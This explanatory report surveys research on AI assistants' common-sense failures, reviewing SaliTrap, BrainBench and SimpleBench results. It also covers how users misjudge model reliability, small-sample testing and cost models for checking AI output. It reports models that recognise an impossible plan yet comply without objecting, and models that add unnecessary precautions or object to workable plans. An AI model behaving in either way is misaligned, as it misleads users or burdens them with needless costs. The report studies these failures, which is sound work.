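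### Tests made from questions that models fail

Sometimes a request contains a plan that cannot work, and the model has to point out the problem. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 such requests. In one, a shopper wants to pay a supermarket with 28 amusement-park tokens and asks how much change to expect. In another, a student plans to start studying the day after tomorrow to improve an exam result that came out the day before yesterday. The requests contain an average of about six distracting numbers, such as prices, distances and times. To succeed, a model has to identify the impossibility and not go on to make the plan or do the sums.

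The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 54.8% of the requests and GPT-5.5 on 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models succeeded on fewer than 30%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity in CORE-100, succeeded on only 14.4% here. The tests differ in many ways, including that Wu and colleagues wrote their requests in Chinese, but the contrast suggests that choosing well between two options is a different skill from objecting to a request that offers no workable option.

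These percentages don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues say they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to measure how common they are. They gave each candidate request to strong models and kept it only if it caused a failure. If a model spotted the impossibility too easily, they had another model rewrite the request to hide it better. All four models they used for this were also among the 12 they later evaluated. Suppose a model mishandles 20 out of 1,000 ordinary requests, a failure rate of 2%. If it is then tested on only those 20, it may fail nearly all of them, but its failure rate in ordinary use is still 2%.

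The scoring is also strict. GLM-5.1 identified the impossibility but complied anyway in 44% of cases, and Wu and colleagues count each of these as a failure. That is reasonable if the objection appears only in the model's working or is buried in calculations. But an objection at the top of the answer gives the user the warning she needs, even if a pointless calculation follows. A more serious weakness is that SaliTrap has no matching requests whose plans would work. A model that raised a plausible objection to every plan could score very well, and the test would not measure how many good plans it had rejected.

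*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) covers a wider range of mistakes, with 100 short questions in 20 categories. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it answers), got 80.3% right. The models averaged 40% both on questions about objects that have to be present and on questions about what someone can see from a particular position. They averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, perhaps because the classic puzzles on that subject are widely known.

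BrainBench has no human baseline, and some of its answers are debatable. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider. Tang's answer is to call, but many people would look up the steps on their phone. The scores for single categories are also unreliable because each category has only five questions. Tang's totals of 300 answers per model imply that each question was run three times, although Tang reports ten runs. Extended thinking appears to lower Opus 4.6's score by 20 points on questions about the scope of a word, but that is a difference of three answers out of 15.

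### Rising scores on SimpleBench

Scores on SimpleBench, an older test, have risen quickly. According to Epoch AI, it has 213 multiple-choice questions that involve space, time, social cues or a trick, with six options each. The published score is the average of five runs, and guessing would give about 17%. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models tested, scored 41.7%. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the SimpleBench table with 76.4%. A newsletter by Doroshenko reported 81.9% for Claude Fable in June 2026. According to the third-party site Tabbit, by September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, both above the human baseline of 83.7%. These last scores are second-hand, and Tabbit notes that Fable 5.1's settings are undisclosed.

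The rise is too large to dismiss, but there is little evidence that models have overtaken people. The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, or 225 answers in all. Even if those people were typical, sampling error alone makes the baseline uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, which is more than the models' 3-point lead. The standard prompt also gives the models some help that most users don't, by telling them that they are experts at reasoning who always pick the most realistic answer.

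The results from SimpleBench and SaliTrap are compatible. SimpleBench's questions were meant to be hard for the models of 2024, and models have had two years to improve since then. Wu and colleagues chose theirs to make models from 2026 fail, so low scores are to be expected. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and both would probably do better than the models in those papers. But a score of 86.6% on SimpleBench still means wrong answers to about 29 of 213 questions that people with a high-school education mostly find easy.

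### Is the knowledge missing or just not applied?

A model might recommend walking to a car wash because it lacks the fact that the car has to be there, or because it has the fact and doesn't use it. Wu and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They took cases where four models had recognised an impossibility but complied anyway, and asked whether the statement was physically realistic, without the surrounding task. The models then gave a sound answer in 90% to 97% of cases.

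This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the models had already shown some awareness of the problem in all of those cases. It is not surprising that they could describe it when asked directly. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the more interesting cases, where a model carried out the whole task without objecting. DeepSeek R1 did this for about 60% of the requests.

Jo provides better evidence, although only for one question and one model. In all 20 trials without special instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash. Jo then asked, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20. The follow-up is a leading question, but it contains no fact the model could have lacked. In another 20 trials, the instructions included details about the user, such as that her car was parked in the driveway. The model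 recommended driving in only 6 of them, so providing the facts was often not enough.

Li and colleagues had more success when they stated the requirement. They added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of similar length about the couch's grey cover. The relevant clause improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one did, and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12 points more. It made little difference to models that already rarely missed constraints.

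On balance, it seems models usually have the knowledge but fail to apply it, at least for simple physical facts. If so, a user can prevent many of these errors by saying what the plan requires ("the car has to be there") as well as describing the situation ("the car is in the driveway"). But this only helps with requirements she has already thought of, which are the ones she is least likely to need help with.

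### Why studies of prompting disagree

If models have the knowledge, a general instruction might be enough to make them use it. Jo had Claude Sonnet 4.5 use STAR, a job interview formula, to write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. Its score on the car wash question rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures. When Wu and colleagues told models to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, GLM-5.1's success rate rose from 26% to 57% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 13% to 43%.

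Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models and found almost no benefit. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a gain in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In that case, telling DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 0.04.

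Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Jo and Wu and colleagues used only questions where a constraint applied or a plan was impossible, so an instruction that made a model more cautious on every question would look like an improvement. Li and colleagues also tested cases without a constraint. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions left its pA almost unchanged but raised its pR by 0.05, so selectivity fell. In a separate trial, they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. Its rate of unnecessary precautions in cases without a constraint rose by 31 percentage points, and its selectivity dropped from 0.84 to 0.53.

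One-sided counting cannot be the whole explanation, because the instructions also failed to reduce missed constraints. GPT-5.4's misses in CORE-100 were all in the 16 presence scenarios, and correcting them would have raised its pA from 0.92 to 1.00. None of the three instructions raised it by more than 0.004. Breaking a goal into steps is quite similar to the part of STAR that Jo thinks made it effective, so the contrast with Jo's 17 out of 20 needs another explanation.

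A model's common sense may depend on whether it reasons before it answers. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right answer on every trial when the same STAR instructions stood almost alone. Jo ran no trials without STAR, so some of that success may be due to the newer model. But when Jo put STAR inside the 60-line instructions of a working interview-coaching product, the score fell to 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it has reasoned. One reply recommended walking, then correctly worked out that the car had to be there.

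Language models write their replies from beginning to end, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. Li and colleagues asked for the choice on the first line of the reply, which may have undermined their instructions. The one gain that survived was on DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it replies. That fits this explanation, but a single small gain is weak evidence. Asking an assistant for "just the answer" may cause the same problem, particularly with a model that does not reason before it replies.

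An individual user can ask the model to state the goal and what that goal requires before it recommends anything. This takes a few seconds and may catch an omission. It may also make the model object to more plans that would have worked, and nobody has shown that it makes a model reliable across different kinds of question.

### Requests that remain risky

The strongest evidence of gaps in common sense concerns errands that require the user to bring something, such as returning a hired van, having a bicycle repaired or showing an original document at a counter. These have the same structure as the car wash question. The risk of a wrong answer is greatest when the request also mentions something that makes a shortcut attractive, such as the place being just around the corner. Some models now handle most of these errands correctly, but performance varies so much between models and wordings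 that users should not assume theirs does.

Requests that take a plan for granted are also risky, especially when they contain many figures. Wu and colleagues found that models succeeded less often as the number of distracting figures increased. Asking "Will this work?" prompts the model to consider whether the plan makes sense, but a user who takes the plan for granted asks for a calculation instead, such as "How many trips will it take, and what will it cost?" There is good evidence that models often fail on such requests, but the way Wu and colleagues selected theirs makes it impossible to say how often models fail on plans that people actually bring to an assistant.

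Advice to take a precaution needs a different kind of doubt. If an assistant recommends hiring a van, driving a short distance or calling a professional, it may be applying a constraint that doesn't exist in this case. The ten models in CORE-100 made such errors at rates of 12% to 39%, compared with 10% for the human raters. These figures are a reason to ask what a precaution is for before paying for it, but not to dismiss a warning about chest pain, because the scenarios exclude contested medical questions and similar cases.

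BrainBench gives weaker grounds for caution about two more kinds of request. The first depends on what someone can see from their position, such as whether a driver would notice a sign behind a hedge. The second depends on what a remark is meant to achieve, such as whether a colleague who says the room is cold wants someone to close the window. Models averaged 57% on the second kind, and extended thinking raised the scores of both models that Tang tested with and without it. But each category has only five questions, so these results are more useful for deciding what to test in an assistant than for predicting how it will perform.

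## Estimating how reliable a system is on a given task

Knowing which kinds of request are risky does not tell a user how often her assistant will fail on her requests. Most people judge this from the answers they have already seen. A small test on their own cases is better evidence, though it rules out less than most would expect.

### Success on hard questions as evidence about easy ones

If models made errors only on questions that people find hard, success on hard questions would be good evidence about easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, dating from 2020 to 2023. The models had to add numbers, solve anagrams, name large cities near a given place, answer science questions and rearrange information such as a conference timetable. Each type of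 task was worded in 15 ways, and each question had a difficulty rating from 0 to 100, based on how often people would expect the average person to fail it.

Accuracy fell as questions got harder, so human intuitions about difficulty were of some use. But models still made errors on easy questions, where users least expect them. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The clearest exception to the errors on easy questions was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

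Suppose a new version of a model scores 70% on hard questions, up from 40%, but still scores 90% on easy ones. A user who notices the improvement may stop checking the answers to easy questions, although one in ten is still wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested no models that use tools or reason at length, so their figures are out of date. Later studies do not repeat their whole design, but some bear on parts of it. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed errors and ambiguities from tests of simple tasks and found that almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test. Models also still miss some things that people find easy. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), more than 80% of people found the words *loll* and *illicit* in letter puzzles, while models missed each of them 98%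 of the time.

Other evidence suggests that what people find difficult is some guide to what models find difficult. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) ranked seven sentence structures by difficulty and found that larger models' rankings were generally closer to people's. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, though GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Overall, a model is more likely to fail a question that people fail, but it may also fail one that people find easy, so a test that leaves out easy questions may miss the errors that would surprise a user most.

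### How people generalise from the answers they have seen

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied what people infer from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples across 79 tasks.

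For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were fairly predictable from the text of the questions. A statistical model of the responses put the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It also predicted that seeing an AI model fail a basic question about colour would make people doubt it on a complex chemistry question, while seeing it succeed would make little difference.

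Expecting someone who solves one problem to solve a similar one is reasonable with people, but it can fail with models. People who saw a correct answer to a puzzle about football players swapping positions became more confident that a nearly identical puzzle would also be answered correctly. Llama-2 70B solved the first puzzle but got the second wrong.

A better model can therefore give its user worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do all arithmetic and nothing else, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The first model's user soon learns its limits, asks 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model's user assumes that it can do all mathematics and asks 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, even though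 her model is at least as good as the first on every question.

To see whether this happens in practice, Vafa and colleagues scored eight real models on how well their answers matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 out of 1, for a user who relies on a model whenever she is more than 50% confident in it. For a user who demands 99% confidence because errors would be so harmful, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, but the highest score was only 0.392. The study makes it plausible that a stronger model can mislead cautious users more, but the measured effect is tiny and rests on predictions of what people would expect after seeing a single answer.

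Experience with an AI system may not correct people's expectations of it. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A language model's performance can be inconsistent even on a single concept. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly and then misjudge whether a passage contains one.

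### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Professionals can also misjudge where a model will do well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the limit of what AI can do as a "jagged technological frontier", where two tasks that look equally difficult to a person may lie on opposite sides. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises their experiment, which first appeared as a working paper in 2023. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

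When developing and marketing a new product, consultants who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Those who scored in the lower half on an initial assessment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for the upper half.

The other task was to solve a brand strategy case using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and only 60% did with both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 had processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial point in the interviews, much like the car wash error, where a less obvious fact was also overlooked in favor of conspicuous numbers. Consultants tended to follow GPT-4's analysis.

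The researchers chose the brand case because it lay outside the frontier, so the result shows how much harm AI can do on such a task, but not how often consultants face one. Someone who had seen GPT-4 do the marketing task well would have had no reason to expect it to fail on the brand case. GPT-4 is several generations old, but consultants would face the same difficulty with a newer model that had a different weakness.

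### Testing a system on one's own cases

Published error rates are a reasonable place to start. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to news questions, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31% and accuracy in 20%, so the relevant rate depends on whether a reader only wants the facts or also needs to cite them. But the assistants have changed since then, and most users ask different questions from the ones the journalists chose.

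Consider an office manager who wants to know how far she can rely on an assistant to plan errands for a small firm. She could test it like this:

1. Take a random sample of requests she has really made, in her original words. If she writes new ones for the test, she will probably include facts that she usually leaves out.
2. Add requests of the rare kinds that worry her, such as returning a hired van, and count the results for each kind separately.
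3. Decide what the right answer is before reading the assistant's reply, using some other source where necessary.
4. Give the assistant each request several times, starting a new conversation each time.
5. Pair each request with a slightly changed version.

Deciding on the right answers takes care. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* reports that correcting one test reduced the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9, because most of the apparent failures were due to bad questions or wrong answer keys. Correcting another test reduced the average only from 16.6 to 15.0. If the office manager finds a failure, she should check her own answer before counting it as the assistant's error.

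A user needs to repeat a request to estimate how reliably a system handles it. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly 7 times out of 10, so someone who asked it three times would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only right answers (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). *Beyond accuracy*, a study of 12 models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several made no mistakes on the runs they completed, but failed to complete at least one.

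The office manager can use some of the changed versions to test whether the assistant notices when an edited fact changes the right answer, as in CORE-100. She should change as little else as possible, because with larger edits it is hard to tell which change made the model answer differently. When Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs from HOB, their earlier set, only four met their later standard for a minimal edit.

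A user can also change details that should not affect how hard the task is. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used a puzzle in which Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is always the number of Alice's sisters plus one. With 60 trials for each set of numbers, an older version of GPT-4 was almost never right on one set and almost always right on another. Models that reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better overall, but their accuracy still varied a lot between sets. A user who had tried only one set could have concluded that a model was hopeless at such puzzles or that it had mastered them.

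Irrelevant information can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding a red herring to tasks from a graduate economics exam reduced the share of correct answers by about 13 percentage points. The drop was 21 points on tasks that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring. Part of this difference is inevitable, since a model cannot do worse on a task it always fails. Still, a test whose questions contain no irrelevant information may overestimate a model most on the tasks it seems to do well.

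### What a small test can show

Suppose the office manager tests 30 requests and the assistant gets all of them right. If it fails on a share *p* of such requests, and failures are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* tests is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Thirty correct answers in a row rule out failure rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, but they do not rule out 5% or 8%. A system with a 10% failure rate would have a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of getting 30 right in a row, which is just under the 5% cutoff. More generally, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p.

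| Clean trials | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that a model with a 5% failure rate would pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 10% | 21% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero |

The same calculation applies to ordinary use. If the tenant has checked 49 letters drafted by her assistant and found no mistakes, the assistant's failure rate on such letters could still be about 6%. If she knows only that none of the letters caused trouble, some may have contained unnoticed errors, and the true rate could be higher.

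In a small test, even one failure greatly changes the estimated failure rate. One failure in 30 is an observed rate of 3.3%, but the true rate could be as high as about 15%. If the office manager then changes her instructions, she should test them on new requests, because the changed instructions may happen to work only on those 30.

Repeated questions do not count as extra requests. Suppose she asks 10 questions three times each and gets 30 right answers. If the model is always right or always wrong on a given question, she has learned no more than from asking each question once, and the failure rate could still be 26%.

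Real models fall somewhere in between. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measured how often models followed all ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 scored 96% on the ordinary measure and 88% on this stricter one. If each version had independently had a 4% chance of failure, GPT-5 would have got all ten right only about 66% of the time, so its failures were apparently concentrated in certain instructions. Qwen3-32B's score fell much further, from 83.1% to 40%.

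Rare kinds of request are a bigger problem for random tests. Suppose 5% of the office manager's requests need something to be present, like the car at the car wash, and the assistant gets these right 60% of the time, roughly the average for such requests in HOB. Each random test has a 2% chance of revealing this kind of failure (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02). A sample of 60 random tests would include only three such requests on average, and she would have about a 30% chance of seeing no such failure (0.98 to the power of 60).

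Testing ten requests of this kind would be much more likely to reveal the problem. The assistant would get all ten right only 0.6% of the time (0.6 to the power of 10). She would need about 250 random requests to make the chance of missing the problem that low.

She can't simply add the two groups together, though. Suppose the assistant gets all 30 common requests right but fails 4 of the 10 rare ones. Its failure rate in the test is 4 out of 40, or 10%. But only 5% of her real requests are rare, so her best estimate for ordinary use is 5% × 40%, or 2%. That estimate is uncertain, because with only 10 tests the failure rate on rare requests could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, and 30 common requests are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent. Even so, she now knows not to rely on the assistant for rare requests without checking.

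### The reliability of the person and the system together

So far the test has measured only the assistant, but whether the hired van gets back on time also depends on what the office manager leaves out of her request and what she does with the reply.

A model can do much better on a task alone than people do when they use it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people were given medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than those who used other sources. Participants who used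 the models also chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

Some participants gave the model too little information, and some did not take up the model's correct suggestions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill may try harder. Newer models may narrow the gap with better questions. Still, nobody would have predicted from the 94.9% alone how badly people did with these models, so a high score on complete, well-written cases is not enough to show that a system will help its users.

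A user can make a system's results better or worse. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 requests right. If the office manager corrects 5 of the 10 errors and wrongly changes 2 of the 90 right answers, she ends up with 93 right. If she wrongly changes 9 right answers instead, she ends up with 86 and would have done better to accept everything. By contrast, the consultants with the brand strategy case did better without GPT-4 than with it. It is therefore worth comparing the combined result with what the person and the system would each achieve alone.

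To measure how well the office manager and the system do together, she can read each reply, write down what she would do, and score that decision. She should spend about as long on each reply as she normally would. She will probably still be more alert than on a busy afternoon, because she knows it is a test. A fairer check is to see how a random sample of last month's errands turned out.

### When an estimate expires

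A test result applies to the model, instructions and mix of requests used in the test. If the company behind the assistant replaces the model, the office manager should repeat the test, even if the new model is better overall. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, were mainly on medium and hard questions, so someone with easy questions would have benefited little.

She can reuse her old cases to see what has changed, but she should add new ones. A small test can easily miss a decline. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 5%, the new model still has a 21% chance of getting 30 cases right in a row. Well-known puzzles make especially poor test cases, because a model may have learned them in training. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on their family puzzles, it went from failing them to doing well, but that would not be evidence that it had improved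 at anything else.

A system also needs a new test when its instructions change, even if the model stays the same. For example, Jo's STAR instructions worked when they were almost the only instructions given, but mostly failed inside a longer set. Adding a page of preferences to an assistant's settings may change its answers to unrelated questions.

The mix of requests can change too. If the office manager's firm starts hiring vans every week, the kind of errand that made up 5% of her requests may grow to 20%. The assistant would be as good as before, still failing on 40% of those errands, but these failures would rise from 2% to 8% of all her requests.

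A successful test can change what people ask a system. After a few months of good advice about errands, the office manager may start asking the assistant about suppliers' contracts. Her results for errands are not evidence about contracts, so she needs a new sample of contract questions before she relies on it there.

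## When to accept an answer, check it or do the work oneself

Once the office manager has estimated how often her assistant fails, she has to decide whether to accept an answer, check it first, or do the work herself. One way to choose is to compare the average loss she would expect from each option.

### The expected cost of each choice

The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is right
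- *L*, the loss if a wrong answer gets through
- *c*, the cost of a check
- *d*, the chance that a check catches an error
- *r*, the cost of redoing the work

If she accepts every answer, she loses L whenever the assistant is wrong, so her average cost is (1 − p) × L. If she checks, she pays c every time. When the answer is wrong, she either catches the error and pays r, or misses it and loses L. Her average cost is then:

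c + (1 − p) × (d × r + (1 − d) × L)

Checking is cheaper than accepting when this is less than (1 − p) × L, which simplifies to:

c < (1 − p) × d × (L − r)

The right-hand side is the average saving from a check, which is the chance that there is an error and she catches it, multiplied by what catching it saves her.

Suppose the assistant plans a user's errands and is right 97% of the time. A wrong plan costs her $200, a check costs $3 of her time and catches 80% of errors, and redoing a plan costs $10. Accepting costs an average of 0.03 × $200 = $6.00 per plan. Checking costs $3 + 0.03 × (0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $200) = $4.44, so she should check. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, accepting would cost $2.00 and checking $3.48, so she should accept. The table adds the option of planning every errand herself, assuming that this also costs $10 per plan and that she makes no mistakes.

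| Assistant's failure rate | Accept | Check | Do it herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.00 | $3.48 | $10.00 |
| 3% | $6.00 | $4.44 | $10.00 |
| 10% | $20.00 | $7.80 | $10.00 |
| 20% | $40.00 | $12.60 | $10.00 |
| 40% | $80.00 | $22.20 | $10.00 |

Accepting the assistant's answer is cheapest when its failure rate is below about 2%, doing the work herself is cheapest above about 15%, and checking is cheapest in between. The 15% limit depends heavily on how good her checks are. If she caught every error, the assistant would save her money even at a failure rate of 69%. *GDPval* (2025), a study of models on professional tasks, estimates the savings from a similar routine, in which an expert reviews a model's work, asks for another attempt if it is unsatisfactory, and finally does the job herself if necessary. This routine can save time and money, but the expert must be able to recognise unsatisfactory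 work.

She will rarely know L exactly. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) suggests estimating it by asking how much she would pay to avoid one error. A rough answer is often enough. If the other numbers are the same as in the first example, checking is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $135.

She won't know the failure rate exactly either, since even 30 clean tests cannot rule out rates just under 10%. Both costs rise in a straight line with the failure rate, so she should use the average of the rates she considers possible, weighted by probability, not the most likely one. If she thinks there is an 80% chance the rate is 1% and a 20% chance it is 10%, the average is 2.8%. She should therefore check, even though checking will probably prove unnecessary.

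### When errors cluster

In the first example, every errand is equally risky. Suppose instead that the assistant is still 97% accurate overall, but only 60% accurate on some kinds of errands that make up 5% of the total, such as those where something has to be present. Out of 1,000 errands, these 50 would produce 20 of the 30 errors.

If she checks only those 50, she spends $150 on checks, catches 16 errors and redoes those plans for $160. The 4 errors she misses cost $800, and the 10 errors among the other 950 errands cost $2,000. The total is $3,110, or $3.11 an errand, compared with $4.44 for checking everything and $6.00 for accepting everything. Planning those 50 errands herself would cost $500 and bring the average down to $2.50.

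Knowing where errors cluster can therefore be worth more than higher average accuracy. An assistant that was right 98% of the time, but whose errors had no pattern that she could see, would cost her at least $3.96 an errand. To bring the cost down to $3.11 while accepting every answer, she would need an assistant that was right 98.4% of the time, which means about half as many errors as before.

This assumes that she can recognise the risky errands at no cost. If she spots only half of them and plans those herself, her average cost is $4.25, only slightly less than if she checked everything. Recognising them may also take some of the same thought as checking, because she has to notice that the car must be there.

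### Overreliance as a response to costly checking

People often accept wrong advice from AI, and some researchers attribute this to cognitive biases. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. They ran five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was generally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies.

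Participants who saw only the AI's suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, which were easier to check. In the largest mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the AI's path was drawn on the maze, because they could see where it went through a wall. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not have this effect. In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong suggestions.

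Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent, as the cost model predicts. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a perfect check is worth at most 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents pays for 30 seconds of work and 0.2 cents for about half a second.

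The studies show that effort and reward influence how carefully people check, but they don't show that people check the right amount. The stakes in the studies were low, and the AI's explanations always revealed its mistakes. When a chatbot recommends walking to the car wash, the reasons it gives may not reveal the mistake.

A worker who checks AI output as much as serves her own interests may still check less than her employer needs. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. Their rule for when checking is worthwhile has the same form as the one above, but they also let the worker choose how hard to check and allow for mistakes when she redoes the work. In their model, a tiny change in her ability to catch errors can move her from checking carefully to not checking.

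A better assistant can have the same effect. Suppose a wrong plan costs the firm $200, but causes the office manager trouble and embarrassment equivalent to losing only $150. When the assistant is right 97% of the time, she is better off checking its plans, and 0.6% of them still go wrong. If its accuracy rises to 97.5%, she is better off not checking, and 2.5% go wrong. The firm's average cost per plan, including her time, rises from $4.44 to $5.00.

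Huang and colleagues show that this can happen even if workers are perfectly rational, but they don't show how often it does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the pressure to skip checks will grow, because the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

How often someone follows an AI isn't enough to show whether she follows it too often, because that also depends on how well the system performs (Irlenbusch 2026, *Human Trust in AI*). *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues 2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines reliance as how often a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with her own judgment.

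Their method uses two reference scores. The *rational baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following one's own judgment. The *rational benchmark* is the score an ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between the AI's answer and their own in each case.

Suppose the office manager and the assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, 50 about figures and 50 about errands. The assistant is right on 45 of the questions about figures but only 15 of those about errands, so the manager is right on the other 35 errand questions. Always following the assistant gives 60 right answers, which is the baseline. Following it only on figures gives 45 + 35 = 80, which is the benchmark.

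If she instead follows it on 60 questions, 30 of each kind, chosen at random, she will get about 52 right, fewer than if she had always followed it. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it on 60 questions would choose all 50 about figures and 10 about errands, and get 76 right. Following the assistant too often therefore loses her only 4 right answers (80 − 76), while following it on the wrong questions loses her 24 (76 − 52). Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss*, and express each as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark. Telling her to trust the assistant less would help little unless she also learned when to distrust it.

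Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it slightly too often, but they lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. The main analysis probably exaggerates this loss, because it compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who in effect knows outcomes that nobody could have predicted. However, Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious method.

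### Losses that are hard to price or fall on others

A one in 1,000 chance of losing $200,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $200. Treating the two as equivalent may suit a large firm that takes thousands of such risks, but not a tenant who would lose her home. Someone who could not recover from a loss should also consider how likely an error is to get through. In the first example, 0.6% of plans, or about one in 170, are still wrong after a check. That rate is fine for errands but could be far too high for doses of a dangerous drug. Doing the work by hand is safer only if the person makes errors less often than that.

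Some reasons for not using AI have nothing to do with errors. Irlenbusch notes that people may resist it on grounds such as agency or dignity. A man who insists on writing his mother's eulogy himself is not relying on AI too little, even if AI would have written a better one.

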